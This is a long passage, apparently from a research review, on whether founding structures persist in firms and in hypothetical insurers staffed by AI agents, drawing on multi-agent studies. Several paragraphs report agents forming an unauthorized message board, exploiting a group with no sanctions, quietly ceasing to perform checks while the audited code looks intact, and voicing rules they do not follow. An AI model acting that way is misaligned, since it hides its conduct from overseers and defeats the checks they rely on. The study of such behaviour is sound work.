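The Italian firms had been in business for 12 years on average when the program began, so they too were well past their founding. Both studies therefore test how long firms keep practices they have adopted, not whether firms are more receptive when they are new. The conditions were also fairly favorable to persistence. An imprint, by definition, persists after the environment changes, but preventive maintenance was as useful to an Indian weaver in 2017 as in 2008, so a mill that still did it was not showing that kind of persistence.

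There are two reasons to expect founding traits to last longer than these practices did. An imported practice has to displace a habit that staff remember and can return to, whereas a new firm has no old habits. Employees also join a new firm knowing roughly what it is like, and those who dislike it can go elsewhere.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The consultants selected practices that had worked in many factories, while founders also adopt some bad arrangements. People can't defend a useless founding trait by showing that it keeps the looms running. Which consideration matters more probably varies from trait to trait, so a single rate of decay for imprints would be as misleading as a single rate for the 38 practices.

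The Indian evidence about managers should carry over better than the rates. A founder's habits, like a consultant's recommendations, last only if someone keeps applying them, and there is no obvious reason for a firm's age to change that.

### When traits last and when they go

After 1945, Zeiss's managers rebuilt much of the firm's old structure without its paperwork. In the Indian mills, by contrast, seven plants posted written procedures on the wall, and all seven took them down. Written instructions do not seem to preserve a practice when the managers who believe in it leave. One exception is the managers' list of roles and responsibilities, which all nine plants left in place, possibly because the managers wanted their staff to know what was on it.

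A trait that depends on one person is fragile, even if that person is powerful. It is more likely to last if it exists in several places at once, as did the practices that executives copied to other plants and the Italian methods that firms taught in classes. A trait that the rest of the industry shares is also safer for as long as the industry keeps it.

Traits also need attention unless something forces people to notice when they lapse. In a mill, a broken loom makes people notice skipped maintenance, but nothing similar happens when they skip a meeting about defects, so the meeting lasts only while a director asks about it. This may be why busy directors mattered so much. They rarely decided to end a practice, but once they stopped asking about it, no one else insisted on it.

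A firm can let a small founding practice, such as its daily charts, lapse without anyone resigning, but a chief executive who replaces the founder's whole way of employing people may lose long-serving staff and, as Hannan and colleagues found, raise the risk that the firm will close. We should therefore expect small practices to disappear quietly, one at a time, and a firm's basic model to last for years and then change all at once, often under a new leader or in a crisis. A firm can gradually lose most of its founding practices while its leaders believe they have kept the founder's model.

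This implies that the four signature boxes on the insurer's claim form would probably outlast a weekly meeting where department heads look for signs of fraud. A missing signature holds up a claim immediately, but if the meetings stop, nobody who didn't attend them will know until a fraud comes to light, and by then the person who called the meetings may have retired.

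## What could hold a founding structure in place when the staff are AI agents?

The signature boxes on the insurer's claim form constrain a clerk who has never heard of the founders, and would constrain an AI agent in the same way. Other things that preserved the old structure, such as department heads who wanted to keep their posts, depend on what people are like.

Suppose a new insurer opens in 2026 with AI agents in place of clerks. Its developers give registry, assessment, payment and archive to four separate agents, because available models make too many mistakes when one agent handles a whole claim. By 2031 a new model can handle a claim from start to finish. If the insurer still uses four agents, they may be an imprint, since the original reason for them is gone.

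Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls groups of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like human organizations, they have to divide work, pass results along and catch errors. But agents do not grow into a role, defend their status, form coalitions or feel responsible. In Liu's account, prompts, memory, logs of past actions, required formats, tools, automatic checks and permissions make their behavior regular.

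Liu's theory assumes this. Liu's simulations and trials with real models compare how well different arrangements of agents perform, but they don't test whether an arrangement lasts. Each mechanism that preserves founding structures in human firms therefore needs a closer look.

### The human mechanisms, one by one

Vested interests seem the easiest to rule out. A human head of assessment loses salary and standing if the insurer merges her department with payment. An agent has neither, and as Liu points out, a developer can copy it, reset it or give it another job with few social consequences. An agent may still argue for its own post. If its instructions are to keep fraud low and it predicts that a merger would raise fraud, it will object for much the same reasons a department head would give. Language models also learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people defending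 their departments. Liu's claim is therefore safer about agents' motives than about what they will write when a manager asks for their opinion.

The people around the agents do have careers. The company that sells the assessment agent wants to keep the contract, and the manager who supervises the agent wants to keep her budget. Among the semiconductor firms Boeker studied, a firm's first strategy lasted longer where the distribution of power favored it. The same could happen in an insurer that employs only a dozen people.

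AI agents are socialized very differently from human newcomers, who take months to learn a firm's ways and learn them imperfectly. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that agree to have a change reviewed before they merge it into a shared program. If a developer replaces one of them, the new agent knows nothing of the agreement, however faithfully the first two kept it, unless it is in a document that every new agent receives. In that case, the new agent has all of it within seconds. The chance that a newcomer learns a practice, which the earlier model of staff turnover treated as a fraction, would therefore be close to either zero or one.

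Agents arrive with something like previous experience, from their model's training. DiMaggio and Powell argued that professional education makes organizations alike, and all the insurer's agents have had the same training, as have those of any rival using the same model. When the insurer changes models, the training of its whole staff changes at once, whereas the specialists who transformed the government agency Tilcsik studied arrived gradually and had to gain numbers and influence first.

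A clerk who has sent claims through four departments for twenty years does it out of habit. Repeating a task does not ordinarily change an agent's model, but language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive. An agent given a log of 500 claims that each went through four departments will probably send the next one through all four too. Liu notes that agents' logs show recurring sequences, such as planning, retrieving, solving and checking, which resemble human routines but lack the judgment people use to repair a routine that breaks. Since an agent's habit is in its log, a developer can end it by clearing the log.

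It is harder to say whether agents take a structure for granted. Employees at Zeiss came to value precision for its own sake, but agents have no obvious way to form that kind of attachment. They may still be less likely than people to question a structure, because their instructions present it as a fact. An agent told that it is the assessment department has little reason to ask whether the insurer needs one.

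Memory can make this worse. Liu warns that agents treat condensed summaries as authoritative, and that a memory entry can become the lasting version of what the system accepts as true. In 2026 an agent might note that the payment agent must never assess claims because it gets the sums wrong, and the note could still be there in 2031, when the payment agent gets them right. On the other hand, a developer can start a fresh agent without the memory, show it some claims and ask how it would divide the work, while a human firm has to wait for a newcomer to ask what a department is for.

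Fear of failure should also become a weaker reason to keep the founding structure. The AI-staffed insurer could run last year's claims through a single-agent copy of itself and compare the results before changing anything. If the new arrangement failed, the insurer could return to the old one the same day. Du and colleagues expect such experiments to be unusually practical with agents, because developers can log the organization's state exactly and, in suitable settings, restore an earlier version of a rule.

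AI agents undercut Hannan and Freeman's argument that the routines that make an organization reliable also make it resist change. Agents could switch from four departments to one overnight and remain just as reliable.

Reorganizing would still carry some risk. Liu uses the term "contextual transaction cost" for the losses and extra work involved in keeping information usable as it passes between agents, including details lost in summaries and the additional checking required. A developer who has spent two years getting four agents to pass claims along without losing information may sensibly leave them alone. A regulator who approved the four-agent arrangement may insist on approving any replacement. Last year's claims also can't show how fraudsters would respond to a new arrangement.

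The same drawback can make a founding structure a poor fit from the start. In Liu's simulations and trials, agents organized like human teams often did worse than agents working from a shared record, because handoffs lost information and reviewers repeated one another's errors. Developers who copy a human insurer's departments would be following the founders of 1925, who copied established insurers, but AI staff may gain less from the arrangement.

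### Four carriers

If agents have little reason of their own to keep a structure, whether it lasts depends largely on its carriers, the places where the organization stores it. In a human firm the most important carriers are people, which is why Zeiss's managers could rebuild their firm in 1945 without its paperwork. The AI-staffed insurer would depend instead on its written instructions. If it lost every agent but kept the instructions, it could recover by the next morning, but if it lost the instructions, the same agents would not know which department's work to do.

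Workers at the Indian mills could ignore the procedures posted on the walls, and the mills later took them down. A program, however, can include instructions in an AI agent's input every time it acts. Developers have four main ways to keep a founding structure in place.

| Carrier | What it might hold at the insurer | Who can change it | If a developer replaces one agent | If a developer replaces the model |
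|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A tendency to ask before spending money | The company that trains the model, or a user with its own copy | The new agent has the same tendency | The tendency may disappear |
| Role instructions | Which agent assesses and which pays | The developers, and agents with permission to edit | The new agent gets the same text | The text stays, but the new model may apply it differently |
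| Shared memory | Precedents, and reasons for past decisions | Usually the agents, as they work | Shared notes stay, and private ones may go | The notes stay, but the new model may apply them differently |
| Program code | A block on payments without an assessor's approval | Anyone with access to the code | The block stays | The block stays |

Model weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. The insurer controls this carrier least, because it would normally rent a model from another company. Companies update commercial models without notice, so Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), who needed a model that stayed the same throughout their study, *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, chose one whose weights they could run on their own machines. An insurer that wanted its agents' tendencies to last would have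 to do the same.

A regulator could easily read and inspect role instructions, but different models can act differently on the same instructions. If the registry agent is told to refer unusual claims to assessment, one model might refer one claim in twenty and its successor one in two hundred. The founding instruction would be unchanged, but the assessment department would have lost most of its work.

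The agents usually write the shared memory, so a structure that depends on it can drift without anyone deciding to change it. A rule enforced by program code applies whether or not an agent has read it or agrees with it. But if the insurer's agents also maintain its software, they may have permission to edit the check that constrains them, so how well a founding rule in code holds depends on who may change that code.

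### Swapping memories and roles

Alisch and colleagues tested how much two of these carriers, role instructions and memory, contribute to an agent's behavior. They created a world of fifty agents that had no task but could post publicly, send private messages or join group workspaces. Each agent had a memory that it wrote itself and a persona, a fixed character description that served as its role instructions.

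In a separate run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. At ten points they saved copies of the agents and swapped persona and memory between the authoritarian agent and each of twenty ordinary agents. Some copies therefore had an ordinary persona with the authoritarian agent's memory, and others had the authoritarian persona with an ordinary agent's memory. Every copy took the same personality tests, and the researchers measured how far its results were from a typical agent's, on a scale where 1 was the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

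Ordinary agents averaged 0.187 and the authoritarian agent 0.898. An ordinary agent scored 0.604 when given the authoritarian memory and 0.567 when given the authoritarian persona. Alisch and colleagues say each exchange moved an agent about 60 percent of the way toward the donor, but measured between the two averages, the memory moved it 59 percent of the way and the persona 53 percent. The two effects probably overlap, because the authoritarian agent wrote the memory and some of its persona must have gone into it.

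If this holds for agents at work, new instructions may change only about half of what an agent does. Suppose that in 2031 the insurer's developers tell the assessment agent to handle whole claims, but leave it five years of notes about passing claims to payment. Because of those notes, the agent may still pass some claims on instead of handling them itself.

The evidence for this comes from only one model and a single, extreme donor, and answers to personality tests may be a poor guide to how an agent would process claims. The scale also measures distance from typical agents in any direction, so an agent could score higher without becoming more authoritarian. In a plot of the main differences, however, the mixed agents fall between the two groups.

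In a second experiment, which measured what agents did, the researchers swapped the memory and conversation history of an authoritarian agent and an ordinary one, left their personas unchanged, and restarted the world. The authoritarian agent had already fallen silent by then. The ordinary agent took no action in 24 hours with the authoritarian agent's memory and history, while an unaltered copy of it took 49 actions. The authoritarian agent took four actions with the ordinary agent's memory and history, while its unaltered copy took none. Their personas alone did not restore either agent's usual behavior.

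The researchers then swapped the memories of two busy agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, in the same way. Leonard regularly corresponded with an agent called Mary Taylor. Without the swap, Mary sent Leonard's account 574 messages in a day. After the swap, Mary sent that account none and sent 30 to the account that now had Leonard's memory. However, Leonard's old account still followed Mary's and kept receiving its public posts. With Jacquelynn's memory installed, the old account replied with 272 messages, all to Mary. The relationship was stored partly in memory and partly in the platform's software, so the swap split it between the two accounts.

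Alisch and colleagues also ran their original world ten times from the same start, which bears on the difference between imprinting and path dependence. In every run, wide early contact narrowed to a few lasting pairs, so the general pattern was predictable from the starting conditions, but the particular pairs were much less predictable. Of 1,225 possible pairs, 544 formed a lasting tie in at least one run, but only 23 did so in four or more. Chance would have produced about 12, given how many lasting partners each agent had, so the starting personas had some influence on who paired with whom. Ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, showed no such excess over chance.

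Changing the model made a far larger difference. Agents with the same personas kept up lasting contact with about three others on Qwen3.5, the main model, and on Llama 4 Scout, but with 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The last two figures come from one run each, though a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance. These were informal ties among agents with no work to do, and a formal division of labor might change less. Even so, if an insurer changed its model but kept its instructions, its agents could consult one another far more or far less than before.

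### Rules that new agents inherit

In Du and colleagues' main experiment, eight agents with set roles worked on a shared software project for 336 steps. In five of the projects they built a program from a skeleton, and in the other five they repaired or extended an existing one. When a problem kept recurring, an agent could propose a rule. To be adopted, a proposal needed at least two supporters, two approvers, a short wait for review and a high enough score, though the system could supply missing approvals after 24 steps. The system then turned the rule into code that could steer agents toward the required work and block changes that broke the rule. Agents could later amend or retire a rule.

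In one run, agents kept having problems with the interfaces between parts of a program. At step 12 they proposed that nobody should approve an interface change without checking it against the written specification and a current test. The team adopted the rule at step 21, amended it at steps 33 and 59, both in the first fifth of the run, and was still using it at the end. This looks a little like a sensitive period, but one rule is not enough to establish that.

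Teams that could make rules this way fully completed 19.8 percent of the groups of related tests that Du and colleagues set, compared with 14.1 percent for otherwise identical teams.

The agents also rarely dropped a rule. Over 60 runs with two of the models, they made 497 proposals and adopted 405, of which 393 were still in force at the end. Only 280 rules met the researchers' standard for sustained use, which required at least two uses on separate occasions and 48 steps between adoption and the last use. At least 113 of the rules still in force had therefore not met the standard. Some were probably too new, but others may have been in force only on paper, as some rules in human organizations are. The rules did persist in a sense, but only through short runs in which the nature of the work did not change, so the results cannot show whether agents would retire a rule that had become a hindrance.

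The experiment closest to staff turnover used entirely new teams. Replacing an agent in this system erases its private memory, workspace, commitments and everything it has learned from experience, but keeps the role for the next agent. The researchers condensed rules made by earlier teams into a package of six. One required an independent review before a merge, and another prohibited rerunning a failed test on unchanged code. Some new teams received the rules only as text, and others also received code that enforced them. The table shows the share of behavioral tests that the finished software passed, across 30 runs of each kind.

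| What the new team inherited | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| Rules as text | 34.6% |
| Rules as text, also enforced by code | 41.2% |

Most of the benefit came from telling the new agents what earlier teams had learned. They gained about 9 points from the text alone, and enforcement added about 6.5 more (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 15.6). Agents seem able to use a written rule without having met anyone who believed in it, unlike the staff of the Indian mills.

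The experiment's design limits what these numbers show. The researchers chose the rules, though not by using the new teams' results, and rewrote them so that a program could enforce them. The runs without rules came from the earlier main experiment. More importantly, the new teams could not propose, amend or retire any rule. The experiment therefore shows that inherited rules are useful to agents who had no part in making them, but not that those agents would have kept the rules if they could have dropped them.

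The rules also came from agents solving problems they had met in their own work, whereas a founding structure comes from developers or a regulator. Du and colleagues did impose such a structure. It included the eight roles, the model, the list of possible actions and a program that chose among those actions. They kept all of it fixed by design, so they did not test whether agents would hold on to it. (Long simulations of AI firms, which the next section covers, bear more directly on that question.)

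In these teams, the language model wrote the code and the messages, but a formula with 32 terms decided what each agent did next. The researchers set the formula's basic weights in advance, with the heaviest penalty on actions that risked breaking an adopted rule. So where code enforced the rules, some of the agents' obedience was built into the founding design. An agent whose language model chose its own next step might follow the same rules less strictly.

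Du and colleagues leave the transfer of rules between models and the gradual replacement of a team for future research. The lack of research on model changes is the largest gap in this evidence, because a change of model is the event most likely to end a founding structure that depends on instructions or memory.

### Human organizations with their rules in code

Some human organizations already store their founding rules in code. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, runs on a smart contract, a program that enforces the rules among its members. The program usually runs on a blockchain, a digital record that many computers maintain together. Members often hold tokens that let them vote, for instance on how to spend a common fund. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1.6 million people took part in more than 13,000 DAOs in 2022. The members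 have ordinary human interests and habits, but their rules are stored in code, which looks like the most durable way to preserve a founding structure when the staff are AI agents.

Tan and colleagues apply Stinchcombe's idea to DAOs. They infer from earlier research that DAOs will keep the structures they are adopting now for a long time, and they recommend studying them to learn how imprinting begins. They pose this as an open question and offer no evidence that the structures last. DAOs would suit such a study because a blockchain records votes and payments from the founding onward, so researchers could include organizations that have since failed and avoid survivor bias.

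Individual cases suggest that code can outlast people's commitment to it. Uniswap, a program for trading digital currencies, released a second version in 2020 that charges 0.3 percent on each trade, a fee no vote can change. Its developers wanted to offer a choice of fees, so they released a third version alongside it in 2021. The founding rule still applies in the second version, but traders can go elsewhere.

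Members can also copy a program, change what they dislike and leave, which is called a fork. SushiSwap began in 2020 as a copy of Uniswap. That year, users of the blogging site Steemit also copied the blockchain it ran on to escape a new owner who had gained control of it. Tan and colleagues consider the threat of a fork a significant check on founders and other powerful members.

Even the blockchain record can be changed. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an early organization called The DAO and took about a third of its money. The code allowed this, but most Ethereum users adopted an altered version of the blockchain that returned the funds.

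Low turnout may have the opposite effect. According to Tan and colleagues, DAOs struggle to get people to vote, as other democratic bodies do. Where a change needs a minimum number of votes, a founding rule can survive because too few members vote.

An AI-staffed insurer would differ from a DAO in who can leave. Its agents could not set up a rival copy of the company unless somebody gave them the money and permission. Its owners could copy the whole company, remove one rule and move customers to the copy. Rules in code would therefore bind the agents much more tightly than the owners.

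Code also covers only part of what an organization does. Members of DAOs go to court over disputes that the program cannot settle, and Tan and colleagues note that researchers who observe these organizations closely have found messy, informal decision-making outside the code. Agents that share a memory could also develop informal practices. Suppose the insurer's payment program releases no money until the assessment agent has approved the claim. After thousands of claims, the shared memory might include a note that assessment nearly always agrees with registry, and the assessment agent might begin to approve whatever registry sends. An auditor who read the code in 2031 would find the founding structure intact, with four agents handling every claim, even though the assessment agent had stopped checking them.

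## Would AI agents keep, change or drop the structure imposed on them?

The assessment agent in that example stops checking claims without deciding to. Agents could also change an organization on purpose if they have permission to redesign it. Few researchers have run simulated organizations long enough to see what agents do with a structure they did not choose. Most experiments on AI teams measure the quality of the work rather than whether an arrangement lasts.

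### Four simulated firms, 1990 to 2040

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) covers the longest simulated period, fifty years. Language models played a technology firm through nine eras, the first beginning in 1990 and the last in 2040. The firm started with $1.5 million and sixteen roles, including a chief executive, several researchers and a Red Team. In each era, three departments read a briefing on technology at that date and wrote memos, the Red Team criticized them, and the chief executive decided what the company would become. A judge then scored the decision, comparing it in the first six eras with what had really happened. The judge also added lessons to a "Playbook", which later memos had to cite or dispute.

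Ghosh ran the simulation four times. Three of the firms changed identity at all eight transitions between eras. One of them began as Switchyard Systems, which sold an email gateway, and ended as Clearbond, which guaranteed the actions of AI agents working without human approval. The fourth firm changed identity at only three transitions, and each time it extended the method it already had.

Ghosh attributes the difference to what the firms remembered. The other three had Playbooks full of lessons about technology, markets and buyers. The fourth had fifteen lessons, all about how to test an idea, such as finding out who would pay and deciding in advance what result would end the project. It ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product. It had adopted this method in the first era and kept it through the arrival of the web, smartphones and language models.

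The fourth firm looks like a case of imprinting, but the cause is uncertain. It was also the only firm whose Red Team kept its own continuous memory across eras. That Red Team set numerical conditions for abandoning each project, and every board adopted them. The Playbook may only have recorded what the firm was already doing under a dominant Red Team. If so, clearing the Playbook would have had little effect, though removing the Red Team might have changed the firm a lot. Ghosh has specified versions of the experiment that remove the Playbook or the Red Team, but has not yet run them.

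The three restless firms are even harder to interpret, because their founding rules required them to change. Their mandate was to become the most important company each era could produce, even if that meant ending the current business. Under another rule, "reinvention by default", anyone who wanted to keep the business had to argue for it. A firm that changed its identity eight times out of eight was therefore obeying its charter. Because the rule stayed in force throughout, these runs cannot distinguish compliance from habit any better than data on insurers from before a repeal could.

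The agents also could not change the organization they worked in, because the experiment's design set the roles, the Red Team, the sequence of memos and meetings, and the Playbook. The firms changed what they sold but kept the same way of making decisions, and Ghosh could not learn whether the agents would have replaced it.

Even the changes of business were narrower than the new names suggest. In all 24 eras that the judge could compare with history, it rated the firm's recognition of the coming technology above its choice of what to build, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In 1996, for example, one department of the first firm proposed ranking web pages by what people clicked on. The board instead built an exchange for business documents, which was closer to its mail gateway, and dropped the ranking project in 1998. Five of that firm's last six names began with "Clear". Human firms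 also often move into markets next to the ones they know.

The four runs are weak evidence because they were few, uncontrolled and not independent. The three later runs used the same model and probably had access to the first run's records, and one reused the first run's company names for the first four eras. In every run, a single model played both the firm and its judge, and the models knew which real companies had succeeded. Scores rose in the later eras, but the judge also complained more about hindsight, so the higher scores may have come more from remembering history than from learning from the Playbooks. The simulation is most useful for suggesting that early lessons, once written down, may constrain an AI-staffed firm more than its formal mandate does.

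### Do agents settle into roles?

Ghosh assigned the roles and kept them fixed. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared fixed roles with ones that agents chose for themselves, across more than 20,000 tasks and with 4 to 256 agents. The table shows four ways of dividing the work and the average quality score, on a scale from 0.25 to 1, that another language model gave the results of each in a pilot with eight agents.

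| Arrangement | How agents get their roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns a role to each of the others | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order, and each chooses a role after seeing the work already finished | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Agents announce what they intend to do, then choose | 0.510 |
| Shared | Agents choose at the same time, with a record of past roles | 0.503 |

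The best arrangement fixed the agents' order and left everything else to them. It also beat the coordinator by 12 to 14 percent in a later test with sixteen agents on three stronger models. The agents with the most freedom did worst, largely because several would take the same role.

Agents that chose their own roles did not settle into them. Over ten tasks, sixteen agents in the sequential arrangement used 115 different role names. That count exaggerates the variety, since "security auditor" and "security reviewer" would count separately, but there was little sign of any agent keeping a permanent role. Specialization did last in a different set of experiments, in which the program kept a profile of each agent's skills and assigned work to match. Roles seem to have persisted only where the system stored something that maintained them.

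Dochkina concludes that giving agents fixed roles copies a human limitation, because an agent can switch freely from architect to analyst. The agent itself can do this, but somebody would have to revise the notes, permissions and checks that other agents have built around its role.

Whether fixed roles help depends on the model. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5 percent better when they were free to organize themselves than when they had fixed roles, while agents using GLM-5, a weaker model in most of these tests, did 9.6 percent worse. Even if the founders of the AI-staffed insurer were right to set up four separate agents in 2026, keeping them in 2031 could be a mistake if models have improved by then. The comparison used only eight agents, invented tasks and a model as judge, so the exact figures matter less than the direction.

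These results give owners a reason to abandon fixed roles, but they don't show that agents would abandon them if they could. Dochkina also removed some agents from a team and switched a quarter of the agents to a different model, and the quality of the work recovered within one round. But a team can recover its quality with an entirely different division of labor, so this is weak evidence of whether a structure survives such shocks.

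### Obeying a manager who cannot punish

In human firms, a structure lasts partly because people are penalized for ignoring it. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) examines teams in which nobody could penalize an agent for ignoring an order. Teams with the same five roles wrote reports about 43 laptops, covering each laptop once as a flat team and once as a hierarchy. In the hierarchy, a manager agent could reject a colleague's work and order a revision, at most twice per report. In the flat team, it could only comment.

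A panel of five models rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful than the hierarchies', at 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5, and the hierarchies processed about 50% more text to write theirs. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports had no clear preference, so the difference in quality may be too small to matter to readers.

The revisions are better evidence of whether structures last. The writers responded to the manager's orders, but the typical new draft kept 88 percent of the old one. They mostly added qualifications, and their finished reports contained 53 percent more words such as "may" and "could" than the flat teams' reports. They complied without rethinking their work, much like the officials in the government agency Tilcsik studied. Agents may therefore keep going through the steps of a founding structure long after those steps have stopped improving the work.

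Agents given a choice do not always accept a structure that can punish them. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Piedrahita and colleagues let agents join either a group that punished members who took more than they contributed or a group that did not. Agents built on GPT-4o joined the first group and cooperated, while agents trained to reason at length chose the second and exploited it. If that result holds more widely, a newer model might drop a check from the organization's founding that an older model would have kept.

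Agents can also add to the structure they receive. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had formed an unauthorized message board. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents played twenty rounds of a game in which each decided how much to pay into a common fund. Where agents could talk before paying, the standard deviation of their estimates of a normal contribution fell from 0.85 in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. They also went from making counterproposals to recommending that everyone continue as before. After the researchers disrupted the groups, the agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their behavior. These were small models playing a simple game, but the result suggests that an agent's statement that a rule still applies is not good evidence that the agent follows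 it.

### The case for a structure that lasts

The strongest reason to expect agents to keep an imposed structure is that they can copy instructions exactly, so staff turnover need not change a written structure. New agents can also use rules that others made, as Du and colleagues found.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) whether advanced AI could keep an institution stable for millions of years. They argue that human institutions drift because members die and their successors interpret the founding documents differently. An institution staffed by AI systems as capable as people could avoid both problems. It could store its goals in many places and protect them with the error-correcting methods used for computer files, so that small changes never accumulated. It could also keep copies of systems that understood the founders' intentions and consult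 them in new situations. If a system in daily use began to drift, the institution could reset it.

This argument concerns what would be possible for an institution committed to staying the same and powerful enough to resist everyone who wanted to change it. Few companies are in that position. The argument also concerns goals more than organization charts, and keeping a goal can require changing the chart. Suppose the insurer's founders wrote that its agents should pay valid claims quickly and catch fraud. An agent that keeps to that goal will propose merging the four departments as soon as a single agent can do the work better. The departments would last only if the founders had written them into the goal, or if the agents could not tell that the departments had become a hindrance.

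The argument is therefore more persuasive about an AI-staffed organization's purposes than about its structure. Human organizations, by contrast, often keep their structure longer than their purposes. A charity may keep its committees for decades while its members forget why it began.

### The case against

An owner can rewrite an AI-staffed company in ways that are impossible with human staff. The insurer's owner could replace every instruction and clear every memory in an afternoon. No agent would resign over the change, whereas long-serving staff in Silicon Valley seem to have resigned when their firms were restructured. The new structure could then be copied as exactly as the old one.

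A change of model gives owners a regular occasion to do this. In an invented example, the insurer adopts a new model every year, and each change has a 10 percent chance of leading the developers to redesign the departments. The original four would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.9^10) and a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty. In this example nothing fades between changes, so founding traits in AI-staffed firms would tend to end suddenly, whereas many of the practices in the Indian mills lapsed one by one.

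The 10 percent figure is the weak point of this calculation. A developer who installs a better model will often want to keep everything else the same, because that makes it easiest to see whether the new model works. If the test is whether the new model can fill the four old posts, it will probably pass, and nobody will ask whether the insurer still needs four posts. The chance of a redesign might then be 2 percent, and the four departments would have a 67 percent chance of lasting twenty years.

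Competition could remove an outdated structure that the owners had neglected. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built an economic model in which people and AI agents form competing firms. A firm can run as many copies of an AI agent as it likes for the price of the computing power. Its output depends on how good its members are at their tasks and on how well they coordinate, which determines how large the firm can usefully become. In their main example, the output per member of a firm peaks when the number of members is

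best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* measures the members' average ability to coordinate. For AI agents that coordinate about as well as the average person in the example (*c* = 0.78), the best firm has about seven members. If *c* rises to 0.90, the best size is between 16 and 17, and if it rises to 0.97, the best size is about 57.

By the same equations, a firm that opened with seven agents and never changed its size would produce about 4 percent less per agent than the best firm when *c* is 0.90, and about 12 percent less when *c* is 0.97. In the model, even the smaller gap drives the firm out of business, because competition lowers the price until the best firms just cover their costs. Real customers do not all leave over a 4 percent difference in price, so an actual firm might keep its founding size for years and lose its market only after agents had become much better at working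 together.

Imas and colleagues assume that firms can take any size and mix of members and can reorganize at no cost. Their model shows which firms competition would favor, but leaves out the inertia that might keep older firms from changing to match them. They stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and note that teams of AI agents currently coordinate badly.

In the same model, competition would do little to remove old structures if *c* exceeds 1. Output per member then keeps rising as the firm grows, and a single giant AI firm ends up supplying a large market. A newcomer with a better structure would have to start at an enormous scale to match its costs. This is close to Stinchcombe's third reason for persistence, weak competition, and the lock-in argument is most plausible here. Very good coordination among agents could therefore remove outdated structures for a while and then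 protect whichever one the winning firm happened to have.

### Rules that require a human

The owners of an AI-staffed company would choose most of its structure, but the law already dictates some of it. German law allows only humans on the management board of a stock corporation. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, requires every director to be human. In Britain one company can be a director of another, but at least one director must be human.

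These rules constrain an AI-staffed company less than they seem to. Directors can delegate nearly all the daily work, and a sole director could spend an hour a week approving whatever the agents proposed. An American limited liability company does not need a board. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that a person could set one up, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

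The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the customer consents, but the customer can then ask for a person to intervene. The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include pricing life and health insurance. Once those duties apply, developers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and companies using them will have to assign that oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

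If governments repealed these rules, the human posts might be among the first things cut. Suppose the insurer employs three reviewers at a total cost of $270,000 a year, and removing their approval step from its software would require $20,000 of testing. The savings would cover the testing in about four weeks, so the board would not have the excuse for waiting that the insurer with human clerks had.

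British experience suggests that some companies would do without human directors if the law requiring them were repealed. Until 2008, when Britain began requiring at least one human director, a private company there could have other companies as its only directors, and some did. But many owners would keep a human in charge for reasons unrelated to the repealed law. Lenders and reinsurers may want a person they can hold responsible, and customers may want a person to appeal to. These would be present conditions, which a company founded after the repeal would also face.

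In an AI-staffed company, a true imprint would most likely come from the people hired because the law required them. A rule that requires human oversight creates jobs, and the people who hold them have salaries, colleagues and a sincere belief that their work matters. They would be almost the only members of the company with a personal interest in keeping its structure, and the owners would ask them whether oversight was still necessary. If the rule were repealed, these reviewers might keep their jobs for the same reasons that the heads of the four departments kept theirs after the database was introduced.

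The agents would not notice a repeal unless somebody changed their instructions or they came across the news. In Agachan and colleagues' experiment, agents obeyed orders that carried no penalty, so removing the penalty for breaking a rule should make little difference while the rule is still in their instructions. How the founders worded the rule may matter more. An agent told to send large claims to a reviewer will probably keep doing so, but one told to send them because the law requires it might conclude that it no longer has to once it learns of the repeal. Nobody appears to have tested this, though a test would be inexpensive.

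Researchers who waited for a repeal and compared companies by founding date could also miss an imprint on the models. If developers had trained a model to defer to human reviewers, every company using it would have that habit, including those that opened after the repeal. The older and newer companies would look alike, so the researchers would wrongly conclude that the old law had no lasting effect. The Lithuanian nongovernmental organizations posed a similar problem.

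*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) argues that regulators need to act before AI-staffed organizations settle into their ways, because institutional design works best before social patterns "calcify". Ruan studied OpenClaw, a loose network of agents that belong to many different owners and meet through public registries and a social network. The argument assumes a sensitive period, but Ruan offers no evidence that agents' patterns do harden. A regulator could order a single company to rewrite its agents at any time, so the advice is more convincing for open networks like OpenClaw, where no single owner can rewrite every agent and each agent has to deal with the others' habits.

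### Taking the enforcement away

No published study appears to have imposed an organizational structure on AI agents, removed whatever enforced it, and measured what stayed. Yehia and colleagues reviewed experiments on authority and punishment among agents and found none that examined whether agents kept complying after the researchers withdrew enforcement partway through. Their own simulation, of drivers and pedestrians watched by traffic officers, is supposed to include a deterrent effect that lasts after the officers leave. But they designed the agents to save the reasons for their decisions and to decide alike in identical situations, which probably accounts for some of that effect.

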